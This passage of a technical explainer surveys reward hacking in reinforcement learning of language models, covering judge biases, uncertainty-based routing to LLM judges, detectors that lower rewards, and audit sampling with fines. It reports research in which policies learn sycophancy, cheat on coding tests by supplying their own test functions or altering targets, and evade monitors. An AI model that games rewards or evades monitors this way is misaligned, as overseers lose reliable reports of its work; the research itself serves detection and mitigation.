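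Mahmoud and colleagues tracked a stricter version of overclaim. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly accepted in the last 25 steps and calculated the share that all three reference models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, which is a persistent error rather than drift.

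### Can a fixed bias make the curves diverge?

Yang and colleagues argue that the divergence can't come from a fixed bias in either judge. Let Q(t) be the average true quality at step t, and let the proxy and gold judges add constants b and c to every answer:

gap(t) = [Q(t) + b] − [Q(t) + c] = b − c

The gap never changes, so the argument holds for a bias that affects all answers equally. Many known judge biases depend on style. If the proxy judge adds b only to answers with a certain style, and a share p(t) of answers has it, then

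gap(t) = b × p(t) − c

The judge's rule is still fixed, but the gap widens as the policy adopts the style.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created this situation. One judge graded each answer, and a second added 0.5 to the reward whenever it detected a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The average gap between the training reward and the first judge's grade was therefore half the share of answers with the feature. In six of eight settings, a four-billion-parameter policy learned the feature, and its reward kept rising while the first judge's grade levelled off or fell. In the other two settings, the policy didn't learn to exploit the bonus, so the reward and the grade didn't diverge despite the same kind of bias.

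In these runs, the widening gap did indicate reward hacking, because exploiting a fixed bias is one form of it. A style-dependent bias in the gold judge is a bigger problem for the argument, because it can make the curves look like those of a hacked run even when the answers improve. Suppose true quality rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while the share of answers with a bulleted summary rises from 10% to 90%, and the gold judge wrongly subtracts 0.2 for such summaries. An unbiased proxy score rises from 0.50 to 0.55, but the average gold score falls from 0.48 to 0.37.

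By contrast, a bias that both judges share can hide a drop in quality. If both add 0.2 for the summaries and true quality falls from 0.50 to 0.40, both scores rise from 0.52 to 0.58 and the gap between them stays at zero. Judges that use the same rubric also share its omissions. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the three reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% without it.

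Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover a bias that varies with the policy's outputs. They also point to which criteria the proxy judge overclaimed, evidence that still relies on the gold judge, and to the outputs themselves, which don't depend on it. Late in training without dropout, answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. A real loss of quality is therefore the likelier explanation, at least for science.

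### Perturbing the outputs

A team can measure a style bonus directly by editing outputs and scoring them again. Some edits, such as inserting a false claim, should lower the score, while others, such as a faithful paraphrase, should leave it unchanged. If removing the headings lowers an answer's score more than inserting a false claim does, the reward model is rewarding style over content.

The result also helps explain a rise in mean reward. If removing headings lowers the score by 0.6 points on average, and the share of outputs with headings has grown from 20% to 90%, then headings account for about 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 points of the rise. Having the judge score the same outputs before and after the edits shows whether it has a style bias too.

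In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write the edits and refined its instructions while reviewing a quarter of the results in each category by hand. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes edits that reverse an answer's meaning, change only its layout, paraphrase it, or change its length without changing the facts. Both sets of edits were designed for LLM judges. *MAWILE* (2026), another toolkit for testing judges, cites reWordBench as a version for reward models. The Evaluator Stress Tests described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* come closest to monitoring for drift because they perturb the policy's outputs during training.

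Tests that edit answers and compare the scores find only the habits that somebody thought to edit. The edits can also make an answer worse. Removing the headings from a long answer makes it harder to read, so a lower score may be fair. A team needs to have people check a sample of the edited answers before it blames the reward model.

### Signals that come late

*Evaluation Blindness* claims that production teams frequently run a trusted evaluation only on the final checkpoint or skip it altogether. A final evaluation may also miss the problem if it uses a general benchmark. Wang, Hao and colleagues' self-praising policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a policy they trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. The researchers suspect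 that the benchmark's judge favours the same habits.

User complaints can reveal faults that no one thought to test for, but their number can also rise because the product gained users, changed its interface or attracted press attention. People complain about refusals and rambling because these are easy to see, but an invented citation may go unnoticed for months.

A product experiment gives the old and new models to random groups of users and compares outcomes such as ratings or return visits. Randomisation rules out most outside causes, though novelty can temporarily improve the new model's results. The experiment also measures what users reward, and if the original annotators overrated flattery, users may too. These results arrive only after the training run is over.

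### Reading three checkpoints

The figures in this table are invented. The reward model, the judge and the prompts are the same at every checkpoint, and the judge grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Checkpoint | Mean reward | Judge score | Agreement rate | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 78% | 310 |
| Step 300 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 74% | 420 |
| Step 500 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 63% | 690 |

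Reward and judge scores are on different scales, so a practitioner would compare whether they rise or fall rather than subtract one from the other. (The capture index would require both in common units.) Both rise from step 100 to step 300. Answers are a third longer, but the judge also rates them higher, so the extra length may well be useful. The four-point fall in agreement could be chance, depending on the sample size.

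From step 300 to step 500, reward rises almost as much as before, but the judge score falls by 0.1. That fall means little by itself, but the lack of improvement, together with an 11-point drop in agreement and a 64% increase in length, suggests that the policy is now gaining reward without getting better. The practitioner would keep the step-300 checkpoint and first test whether length is the cause by recalculating agreement for pairs of similar length.

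If agreement on those pairs is still about 74%, length explains most of the fall. If it has also dropped to near 63%, the policy's outputs have probably changed in some other way that nobody is measuring. The quickest way to find that change is to read the outputs that the reward model scores highest and the judge scores lowest.

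## How are the judge's verdicts combined with the reward model's scores in training?

When the judge only monitors training, the practitioner has to act on its verdicts by hand, for example by returning to the step-300 checkpoint. In other setups, a second check changes the updates during training. The judge may decide the comparisons on which the reward model is uncertain, a detector may lower the reward of suspect outputs, or a router may choose which of several reward models scores each pair.

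Some teams divide the work by type of prompt before training starts, though this doesn't help when an ordinary prompt gets a strange answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models in stages, left mathematics and competitive programming out of the preference stage because later stages could check those answers with rules or by running the code. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts had lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2%. The recipe also used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data, since unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable.

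### Why uncertainty needs a pair of answers

Xu and colleagues measure the reward model's uncertainty for each pair of answers and send only the uncertain pairs to the judge. They work with pairs because a single answer's score has no fixed zero point. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their scores differ. If one model scores every answer to a prompt three points higher than another model does, the difference looks like large uncertainty even though the two models predict the same preferences.

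The reward model reads the prompt and both answers together and outputs one number, an estimate of r(A) − r(C). The arbitrary constant in r cancels, so the data determine a single correct value for any pair of the kind they cover. Training includes each pair in both orders, and the system later averages the two orders, which reduces the effect of which answer comes first.

The uncertainty score comes from a special final layer. An ordinary reward model multiplies its last hidden representation, h, by learned weights. Xu and colleagues use an approximate Gaussian process instead, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain far from its training data. The layer turns h into D = 4,096 features,

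φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

where W and b are random numbers that stay fixed, and a weighted sum of the features gives a raw preference strength, g. After training, one more pass over the preference data records which combinations of features the training pairs covered. The result is a matrix Σ, which is small in well-covered directions and large in directions that few training pairs reached. Then

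u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ) and p = g / u

where u is the uncertainty, p is the estimated reward difference and λ is 10. For an unfamiliar pair u rises, and dividing by it pulls the estimated difference toward zero.

The layer separates two reasons the reward model can be uncertain. If g is near zero but u is low, the reward model was trained on many similar pairs and people would probably disagree about this one, so a judge's verdict adds little. If u is high, the reward model had too little relevant training data, and a judge that generalises better may well rank the pair correctly. The routing rule therefore uses only u. Adding the layer reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

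### From verdicts to advantages

If u is at or below a chosen threshold, the system uses the reward model's difference p. Otherwise, the judge compares the two answers on six criteria, including correctness and verbosity, and returns a winner or a tie. The system converts a win into +2, a loss into −2 and a tie into 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2 means an 88% chance that the winner is the better answer.

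These differences are all that the RLOO method needs, because an output's advantage equals its average difference from the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (sum of p(i, j) over the other K − 1 outputs) / (K − 1)

The table uses the four outputs from the earlier example, where A contains a fabricated citation. The earlier score differences serve as the pairwise model's estimates, the uncertainties are invented, and the threshold is 1.35.

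| Pair | Reward model's difference | Uncertainty | Judge's verdict | Difference used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.9 | 1.38 | B is better | −2.0 |
| A and C | +1.5 | 1.36 | C is better | −2.0 |
| A and D | +2.4 | 1.31 | not asked | +2.4 |
| B and C | +0.6 | 1.22 | not asked | +0.6 |
| B and D | +1.5 | 1.24 | not asked | +1.5 |
| C and D | +0.9 | 1.21 | not asked | +0.9 |

A's advantage falls from +1.6 to (−2.0 − 2.0 + 2.4) / 3 = −0.53. B rises from +0.4 to +1.37 and C from −0.4 to +0.77. D stays at −1.6 because the judge evaluated none of its pairs.

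The mixed differences no longer fit any single set of scores. B beats A by 2.0 and A beats D by 2.4, which implies that B beats D by 4.4, but the table has 1.5. The formula averages over this contradiction. The verdicts also don't record how much better one response is than another, so an invented citation and a slightly clumsy sentence are penalized equally. A verdict that confirms the reward model's ranking can still shrink the reward. If the judge had compared A with D and chosen A, the difference would have fallen from 2.4 to 2.0.

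### How much accuracy does routing add?

Xu and colleagues trained the reward model on 6,766 human-labelled pairs and used DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. For comparison, they also sent the same number of pairs to the judge at random. These are the results on RewardBench:

| Share of pairs judged | Accuracy, uncertain pairs judged | Time | Accuracy, random pairs judged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 107 s | 87.3% | 107 s |
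| 1.9% | 88.0% | 156 s | 87.2% | 149 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 245 s | 87.5% | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 540 s | 88.2% | 361 s |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 609 s | 89.1% | 541 s |
| 100% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Judging only the most uncertain quarter of the pairs gives two thirds of the gain from judging them all. Routing by uncertainty beats random selection by 2.4 points for the same number of judge calls, but this somewhat overstates its advantage because the judge reasons for longer about uncertain pairs. When both methods get about 540 seconds, the lead is 1.5 points (90.6% against 89.1%).

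The gain was larger on RM-Bench, where the reward model is weaker. Sending 26.7% of pairs to the judge, selected by uncertainty, raised accuracy from 68.0% to 76.6%. Random selection gave 73.5%, and judging every pair gave 88.1%.

Combining the two scorers can give better results than using either alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat comparisons, the combination reached 98.3% accuracy at the 42.5% level, while neither scorer alone reached 96%. The two scorers evidently make different mistakes there, and the uncertainty score often correctly indicates which one to trust.

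### How much better are the trained policies?

The accuracy gains carried over only weakly to training. Xu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama policy on 19,456 prompts, with four outputs each, and compared its answers on Arena-Hard with those of an older GPT-4 model. GPT-4.1 picked the winners. The policy won 24.5% of comparisons before training and 28.1% after training on the reward model alone.

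| Share of pairs judged in training | Win rate, uncertain pairs judged | Win rate, random pairs judged |
|---|---|---|
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Routing by uncertainty raised the 28.1% win rate by 0.8 to 1.7 points, but each win rate has a confidence interval of about two points either way, and the tables give results for only one trained policy per setting. Two of the three settings that sent random pairs to the judge did worse than using no judge. Better verdicts on random pairs shouldn't hurt, so chance probably explains much of the variation, although the fixed size of the verdicts could also contribute. On AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark with an LLM judge, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.4% to between 26.3% and 26.5%. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, the averages were 7.65 without the judge and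 7.63 to 7.71 with it.

Training went through the prompts only once, in about 76 batches, so the policy may not have moved far enough for drift to matter much. A longer run could benefit more from the judge, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

A threshold chosen on a benchmark can also send a different share of pairs to the judge in training. At 1.35, the system sent 24.1% of RewardBench pairs but only 6.6% of training pairs. If a team keeps the threshold fixed, a rising share of uncertain pairs is an easily tracked sign that the policy is moving away from the reward model's data. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training so that requests stay within the judge's limit. That would keep the loop from stalling, but it would also hide the rise and leave more unfamiliar pairs to the reward model just as they become common.

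### What judging costs in time

A group of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four outputs and 28 for eight. Each batch in Xu and colleagues' training had 256 prompts with four outputs each, or 1,536 pairs, and their DeepSeek-R1 service accepted 200 requests a minute. Judging every pair would have taken at least 7.7 minutes per batch, or nearly ten hours over the run. The 21,363 requests at the lowest threshold needed at least 1.8 hours. The training loop sent requests asynchronously, so it didn't have to wait for all of that time. *RRC* (2026), a paper on rewards built from rankings, similarly reduces waiting by running eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs and overlapping the judging with policy updates.

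*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports judging time for two training runs that differed only in the scorer. An eight-billion-parameter judge that generates text took 89,912 seconds, about 25 hours. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model (a light classifier that reads the model's internal activations) took 8,390 seconds, or 2.3 hours. The saving in total training time was less than elevenfold, because judge calls ran in parallel and the rest of the loop took just as long in both runs. The policy trained with the probe also scored higher on a science benchmark, 0.643 against 0.594.

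The probe had learned from 500 answers that GPT-4o labelled for about $2.43. This is another way to combine a strong judge with a fast scorer, in which the judge supplies training labels and is not used afterwards. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, where a fast reward model starts from a judge's weights and learns from its graded verdicts. Once frozen, such a scorer can drift like any other reward model.

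### Choosing among several reward models

A loop can also use several fast reward models with different strengths. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a router that picks one of four small reward models for each pair. Each pair then needs one reward-model call instead of the four needed for a majority vote.

Before training, the router learns from 50,402 human-labelled pairs which reward model tends to rank each kind of pair correctly. During training, it estimates each model's usefulness and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. For each pair, it draws a random value from each model's range of plausible estimates and uses the model with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. Models with few results so far have wide ranges, so the router still tries them.

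The policy trained with the router beat its starting point in 63.2% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, compared with 61.9% for the best single reward model, 60.8% for a majority vote and 58.4% for random choice. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy was 75.7% with the router and 74.5% with the best single reward model.

No trusted judge checks the router's choices during training. The policy learns by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other, and a low DPO loss counts as a success for the router. The loss is also low when the policy already favours the answer labelled as better, even if that label is wrong. Wu and Lu replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs to check the labels, and the online feedback raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.2%. If all four models overrate the same habit, switching between them can't correct the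 error.

### When the reward model is confident and wrong

Routing by uncertainty can miss errors in a similar way, because the judge never sees pairs on which the reward model is confident. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, defines a measure of this problem called the confident false rate, which is the share of all pairs that the reward model ranks confidently and wrongly. Each answer's score has an interval, and a ranking counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap.

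Suppose a reward model is confident and right on 60% of pairs, confident and wrong on 10%, and uncertain about the other 30%. A judge that is right on 90% of the uncertain pairs brings total accuracy to

60% + 0.9 × 30% = 87%

Even a perfect judge would only bring it to 90%. The other 10% never reach it.

Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with the reward model making a sizeable share of its errors on pairs it scores with low uncertainty. On the hard part of RM-Bench, accuracy reached 65.3% when 44.1% of the whole benchmark's pairs went to the judge, well below the judge's own 78.9%. On RewardBench's safety comparisons, judging 42.5% of pairs gave 90.0% accuracy when the system chose them by uncertainty and 91.6% when it chose them at random, so uncertainty was a poor guide to the safety errors. Xu and colleagues' conference poster reports that uncertainty correlated only weakly with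 accuracy, at −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench, with uncertain pairs more often wrong.

A better uncertainty method may reduce the problem. *RewardUQ* found that the reward model's size and starting weights mattered most. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that existing methods generally did better than random selection, but their results varied across datasets and measures.

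Training may also make the problem worse. The uncertainty score measures how far a pair lies from the training data, as the reward model represents it. An exploit that uses familiar features, such as extra length or agreement with the user, can lie close to that data. An overrated answer loses its reward only if its uncertainty is above the threshold, because only then does it go to the judge. Over a long run, the policy would therefore gain most from errors the reward model is confident about. This is a prediction from the rule, and Xu and colleagues' short runs don't test it. Sending a random sample of confident pairs to the judge would at least show whether it is happening.

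### Detectors that lower the reward

A detector can check for exploits directly, regardless of the reward model's confidence. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one against a language model that learns to earn high scores from a frozen reward model while evading detection. The detector, a network of 25 to 50 million parameters, learns to distinguish these exploits from good answers using the reward model's internal activations. They call it an "Auditor", but it writes no reasoning and scores every rollout, so it is closer to a second reward model than to an LLM judge.

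In ordinary training, the detector then scales each reward:

gated reward = R × a^γ

Here R is the reward model's score, a is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the gate is. On 1,000 highly scored test answers, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, while the detector's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the detector's average for genuine answers keeps 79% of its reward, and one at its average for exploits keeps 4%.

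The formula works only with positive rewards. Multiplying a raw score of −0.4 by 0.04 gives about −0.02, so the gate would raise the flagged answer's score. A team would first have to rescale raw scores to positive values.

Beigi and colleagues tested three policies of seven to eight billion parameters for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), excess length and cheating on coding tests. For the Llama-3.1-8B policy, ordinary training raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the gate, the rate ended at 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost as high as without it. Cheating rose from 3.8% to 56.9% in ordinary training and to 18.4% with the gate. Retraining the reward model on the attacking model's answers helped less; sycophancy ended at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%.

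The detector mostly catches the kinds of faults it was trained on. Training on sycophancy transferred fairly well to length, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code cheating was much weaker. Beigi and colleagues also note that the detector may miss faults that come from the preference data itself, and that it requires access to the reward model's internals.

They freeze the detector while training the policy and argue that practice against a deliberate attacker has made it robust enough. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a reason for caution in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on coding, medical chat and biography writing, with ten runs per setting. The rewards came from tests and other automatic scoring that had known loopholes, and either an LLM judge or a probe monitored the policy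 for reward hacking. In the coding task, policies repeatedly learned to evade monitors that had been accurate before training. Simulated monitors with lower accuracy but purely random errors did as well or better, because random errors give the policy no pattern to exploit.

Wong and colleagues' probes read the policy's own activations, which training can shift. Beigi and colleagues' detector reads a frozen reward model, so the policy can influence the detector only through the text it writes. The policy therefore can't evade the detector by changing its own activations, but it could still learn wording that the detector misjudges.

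Wong and colleagues also compared penalising flagged outputs with dropping them from the update. A penalty makes the flagged output less likely, so the policy learns from what the monitor flags. Dropping the output removes its reward without teaching the policy to avoid it. For the group of four above, the different arrangements give these RLOO advantages:

| Arrangement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
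| Judge only observes | +1.60 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −1.60 |
| Judge decides the two uncertain pairs | −0.53 | +1.37 | +0.77 | −1.60 |
| Detector scales the rewards | −0.23 | +0.82 | +0.18 | −0.77 |
| System drops A | none | +1.05 | +0.15 | −1.20 |

The third row uses γ = 2 and assumed detector estimates of 0.21 for A and 0.89 for the others. In the last row, the system removes A before computing the advantages.

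In the coding task, stronger penalties suppressed more reward hacking but also pushed policies more strongly toward evading detection. With probes, dropping flagged outputs stopped the policy from shifting its activations, though it could still exploit the probe's existing blind spots. With LLM judges, dropping flagged outputs did not help. More capable judges were harder to evade, but when a policy learned to evade one judge, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell.

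Wong and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked. They flagged outputs at a lower threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or dropped the outputs that a probe flagged. The improved judge monitors suppressed reward hacking in both medical chat and biography writing. The improved probe suppressed it in medical chat but helped only slightly with biographies. The biography probe had caught 68% of the cases in its training data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during the run.

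## Which outputs should be audited, and what should a failed audit cost?

The detectors above score every rollout, but an LLM judge or a full test suite is usually too slow for that. A team that audits only a sample has to decide which rollouts to check and what reward to give the ones that fail. These decisions depend on each other because an output's advantage depends on its own reward and on those of its siblings (the other outputs to the same prompt).

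*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no analysis of the training logs can replace an audit. Suppose an automatic checker accepts answers X and Y, and one of them is a cheat. The rewards, gradients and logs are the same whichever one it is, so a rule that uses only these records would make the same update in both cases, and in one of them it would suppress the correct answer. A person who reads the two answers may spot the cheat, but reading them is already an audit. In the paper's experiment, the policy had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the checker looked only at the last two. Without audits, the checker ended up accepting 99.4% of answers, though only 2.2% of all answers were correct.

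Developers penalize failed checks very differently. Beigi and colleagues only discount the reward of a suspect output. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on training two models, describes a harsher penalty. When a grader confirms that an output exploited a loophole, the system sets its reward to zero and then recomputes the group's advantages. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of logged outputs throughout training, but the developers had also closed loopholes beforehand, and the figure excludes any hacks the grader missed. Other designs also subtract a penalty, so that an output that fails an audit gets a lower reward than an honest poor answer.

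### Frequent small fines against rare large ones

Wang and colleagues tested fines on the Qwen policy and Qwen reward model from their rent-seeking experiments, with a design borrowed from models of tax evasion. The system audits each rollout with probability p and changes an audited rollout's reward to

R = gold reward − F × max(0, rent − τ)

where rent is the part of the proxy reward that gold reward doesn't support, F sets the size of the fine, and τ is a tolerance. They set τ at the level of rent that 10% of outputs exceeded before RL.

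For example, an output with a proxy reward of 2.0 and a gold reward of 0.8 has a rent of 1.2. If τ is 0.7, that is 0.5 over the tolerance. An audit would change the output's reward from 2.0 to 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7 with F = 5, or to 0.8 − 25 = −24.2 with F = 50.

Wang and colleagues kept the expected fine, p × F, at 1, so frequent audits carried small fines and rare audits carried large ones. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime predicts that all these combinations deter equally, because a rational offender would weigh only the expected fine. Wang and colleagues chose an expected fine of 1 after pilot runs of 150 steps, in which it closed 44% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on gold reward alone. Expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 closed 17% and 20% of the gap.

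At that level, the average reward over audited and unaudited cases is

gold reward + (1 − p) × rent − max(0, rent − τ)

At every audit rate tested, each extra unit of rent above the tolerance therefore lowers the expected reward by p. Rent below the tolerance still raises the expected reward.

The main outcome was how often two Gemma 4 models, neither used in training, chose the final policy's answers over the starting policy's on 300 prompts. The capture index is the share of the proxy gain that is rent.

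| Training condition | Rollouts audited | Fine F | Win rate | Capture index | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 | 424 |
| Random audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 | 479 |
| Random audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 | 416 |
| Random audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 | 504 |
| Random audits without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 | 423 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 | 470 |
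| Gold reward for every rollout | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 | 525 |
| Length penalty | 0% | – | 60.4% | 0.60 | 152 |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 0% | – | 61.4% | 0.22 | 728 |

The last three conditions had two runs each, and the others had three. Across the three random conditions with fines, the win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in p, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points. Wang and colleagues chose this analysis beforehand, and the slope was nearly the same using each judge alone.

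Nearly all of the rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only half a point, less than the 1.9-point standard deviation across the three runs at 5%. The result is better evidence against very rare, very large penalties than for auditing as much as possible.

Frequent audits also put more gold reward into training, which could improve the policy without any deterrence. Wang and colleagues tested this at a 5% audit rate by replacing the proxy reward with gold reward on audited outputs, without a fine. This raised the win rate by 1.4 points over no audits, compared with 4.3 points when they added the fine, so the fine accounts for about two thirds of the gain at that rate. They ran no such control at 20%, where gold reward replaces four times as many scores.

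Rare audits with severe penalties halved the capture index, but gold reward ended at 1.72 standard deviations, barely above the 1.67 without audits. The index fell mainly because the proxy reward rose less. The penalties discouraged some of what the reward model overrates, but they didn't produce answers that the judges much preferred.

### How one large fine distorts an update

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the weak result at 2% to extreme advantages, which RLOO doesn't rescale. Suppose eight outputs have the same reward, and an audit then lowers one of the rewards by 25. That output's advantage is −25, and each of the other seven gets an advantage of 25/7, or about +3.6. If the audit lowers the reward by 2.5 instead, the advantages are −2.5 and about +0.36.

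The seven siblings may contain the same fault as the fined output, but training makes them more likely because the system didn't audit them. With p = 2%, the system audits about ten of the 512 rollouts in a step and fines only those above the tolerance, so a few outputs can dominate the update. The lowest advantage in the runs was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits.

The effects of rare penalties for failed audits would average out over very many steps. They have less chance to do so in a run of 600 steps, and each update also changes which outputs the policy writes next. This explanation is plausible, but no condition tested it directly by capping the advantages while keeping the penalties.

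### Random and targeted audits

For targeted audits, Wang and colleagues scored each rollout with a second reward model from the Llama family. The system audited a rollout if the Qwen reward model scored it above the Llama one by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of outputs before RL. During training, the two models' scores diverged, and the share of outputs selected rose to 8.2%. A team with a fixed audit budget would have had to raise the threshold or stop auditing early.

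Targeted audits had the highest win rate of any partial auditing method. Their win rate was 2.3 points above that of random audits at 5%, but the interval for that difference runs from −1.0 to 5.3 points. Per thousand audits, the gain over no audits was 0.28 points for random audits and 0.26 for targeted ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones.

That comparison favours the random condition, because it used fewer audits and the first audits help most. At a 20% rate, random audits gained only 0.08 points per thousand and ended with a lower win rate than targeted audits, despite using 2.4 times as many. A fairer test would audit 8.2% of rollouts at random, to match the targeted condition. Interpolating between the results at 5% and 20% suggests a win rate of about 71%, which would put targeted audits about two points ahead, a difference well within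 the uncertainty.

The gold reward and the judges rank the auditing methods differently. The gold reward ended at 1.67 standard deviations with targeted audits, the same as with no audits, and at 1.90 with random audits at 20%. The judges are the better measure for audited runs, but the evidence for targeting is weak because its lead is small and appears only with the judges.

With a fixed threshold, the policy could also learn to keep its outputs just below the level that triggers an audit. Taxpayers tend to report incomes just below the level where a higher rate begins, and economists measure this "bunching" by counting the people in that narrow range and comparing the count with a smooth curve fitted to everyone else. Wang and colleagues applied this method to the disagreement between the two reward models. Just below the audit threshold, they found 3.7% more training outputs than the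 curve predicted. With random audits, which have no threshold, the excess was 0.1%. The difference is 3.6 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.6. The interval includes zero, and the share of outputs above the threshold rose during training, so the policy wasn't avoiding audits on a large scale.

The two conditions without gold reward did worse than no intervention. In pilots, the length penalty had kept answers close to their original 240 tokens, but over 600 steps it shortened them to 152. Its low win rate may be due more to poor calibration than to a general problem with controlling length. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores led to answers of 728 tokens. Gold reward was slightly higher than without audits, but the win rate with the judges was lower, and the two runs differed considerably.

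### Why a hack gains most when few siblings pass

Wang and colleagues targeted outputs that the reward model probably overrates, without considering how much each one would influence the next update. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected outputs by that influence, using tasks with a quick check and a strong one.

In Li and colleagues' LeetCode task, the policy writes a program and can also supply the test function that the weak check runs. The strong check is the problem's real test suite. In Countdown-Code, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can pass the weak check by changing the target in its own file. The strong check compares the policy's arithmetic with the original numbers and target. Both strong checks are programs that Li and colleagues treat as reliable, not LLM judges. An output that passes the weak check but fails the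 strong one is a hack.

In a group of eight answers to one Countdown-Code problem, an answer that passes the fast check gets a reward of 1.2, and a well-formed answer that fails gets 0.2. If two answers are hacks that pass and the other six fail, the average reward is 0.45 and each hack's advantage is 1.2 − 0.45 = +0.75. If six are hacks and two fail, the average is 0.95 and each hack's advantage is only +0.25. A hack's advantage is therefore three times as large when two answers pass as when six do, and checking every pass takes two strong checks instead of six.

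Li and colleagues therefore sort a batch's groups by how many answers passed the fast check and audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes. They stop after checking a set share of all passing answers, 33% in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code. If training removes hacks, fewer answers pass, so the number of strong checks falls too.

They also choose the penalty from the structure of the group. If a is the reward for passing and b the reward for an ordinary failure, a caught hack receives

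2b − a

which here is 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. This "reflected penalty" is as far below the failure reward as the original reward was above it. In the group with two hacks, the average becomes −0.05. Each hack's advantage changes from +0.75 to −0.75, and each failure's changes from −0.25 to +0.25, so the update reverses exactly.

If the hacks earned the ordinary failure reward, all eight rewards would be 0.2, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the audit. A discounted reward between 0.2 and 1.2 would be worse, because the hacks would keep a positive advantage. The exact reversal requires that every pass in the group is a hack and every other answer earns the same failure reward. But even in a mixed group, a caught hack can never have a positive advantage, because −0.8 is the lowest reward in this task.

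### Hack rates with the same penalty

Every run started from a policy that already hacked in about a quarter of its outputs, and lasted 40 steps. The LeetCode policy had four billion parameters and the Countdown-Code policy three billion. The table compares ways of selecting outputs to audit when every caught hack gets the reflected penalty.

| Task | Outputs audited | Runs | Hacks in the last ten steps | Strong checks per run |
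|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | none | 1 | 53.4% | 0 |
| LeetCode | groups with the fewest passes | 3 | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |
| LeetCode | random groups | 3 | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 |
| LeetCode | random single passes | 3 | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 on average |
| Countdown-Code | groups with the fewest passes | 1 | 0.1% | 1,403 |
| Countdown-Code | random groups | 1 | 50.1% | 2,368 |
| Countdown-Code | every pass | 1 | 0.1% | 5,089 |

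Low-pass audits nearly eliminated hacking in LeetCode within about ten steps. Random audits did little better than no audits, although the rule allowed them the same share of passes. Random audits also ended up using more strong checks, because the policies trained with them kept hacking. Low-pass groups contained more hacks from the start. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks on them found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on random groups.

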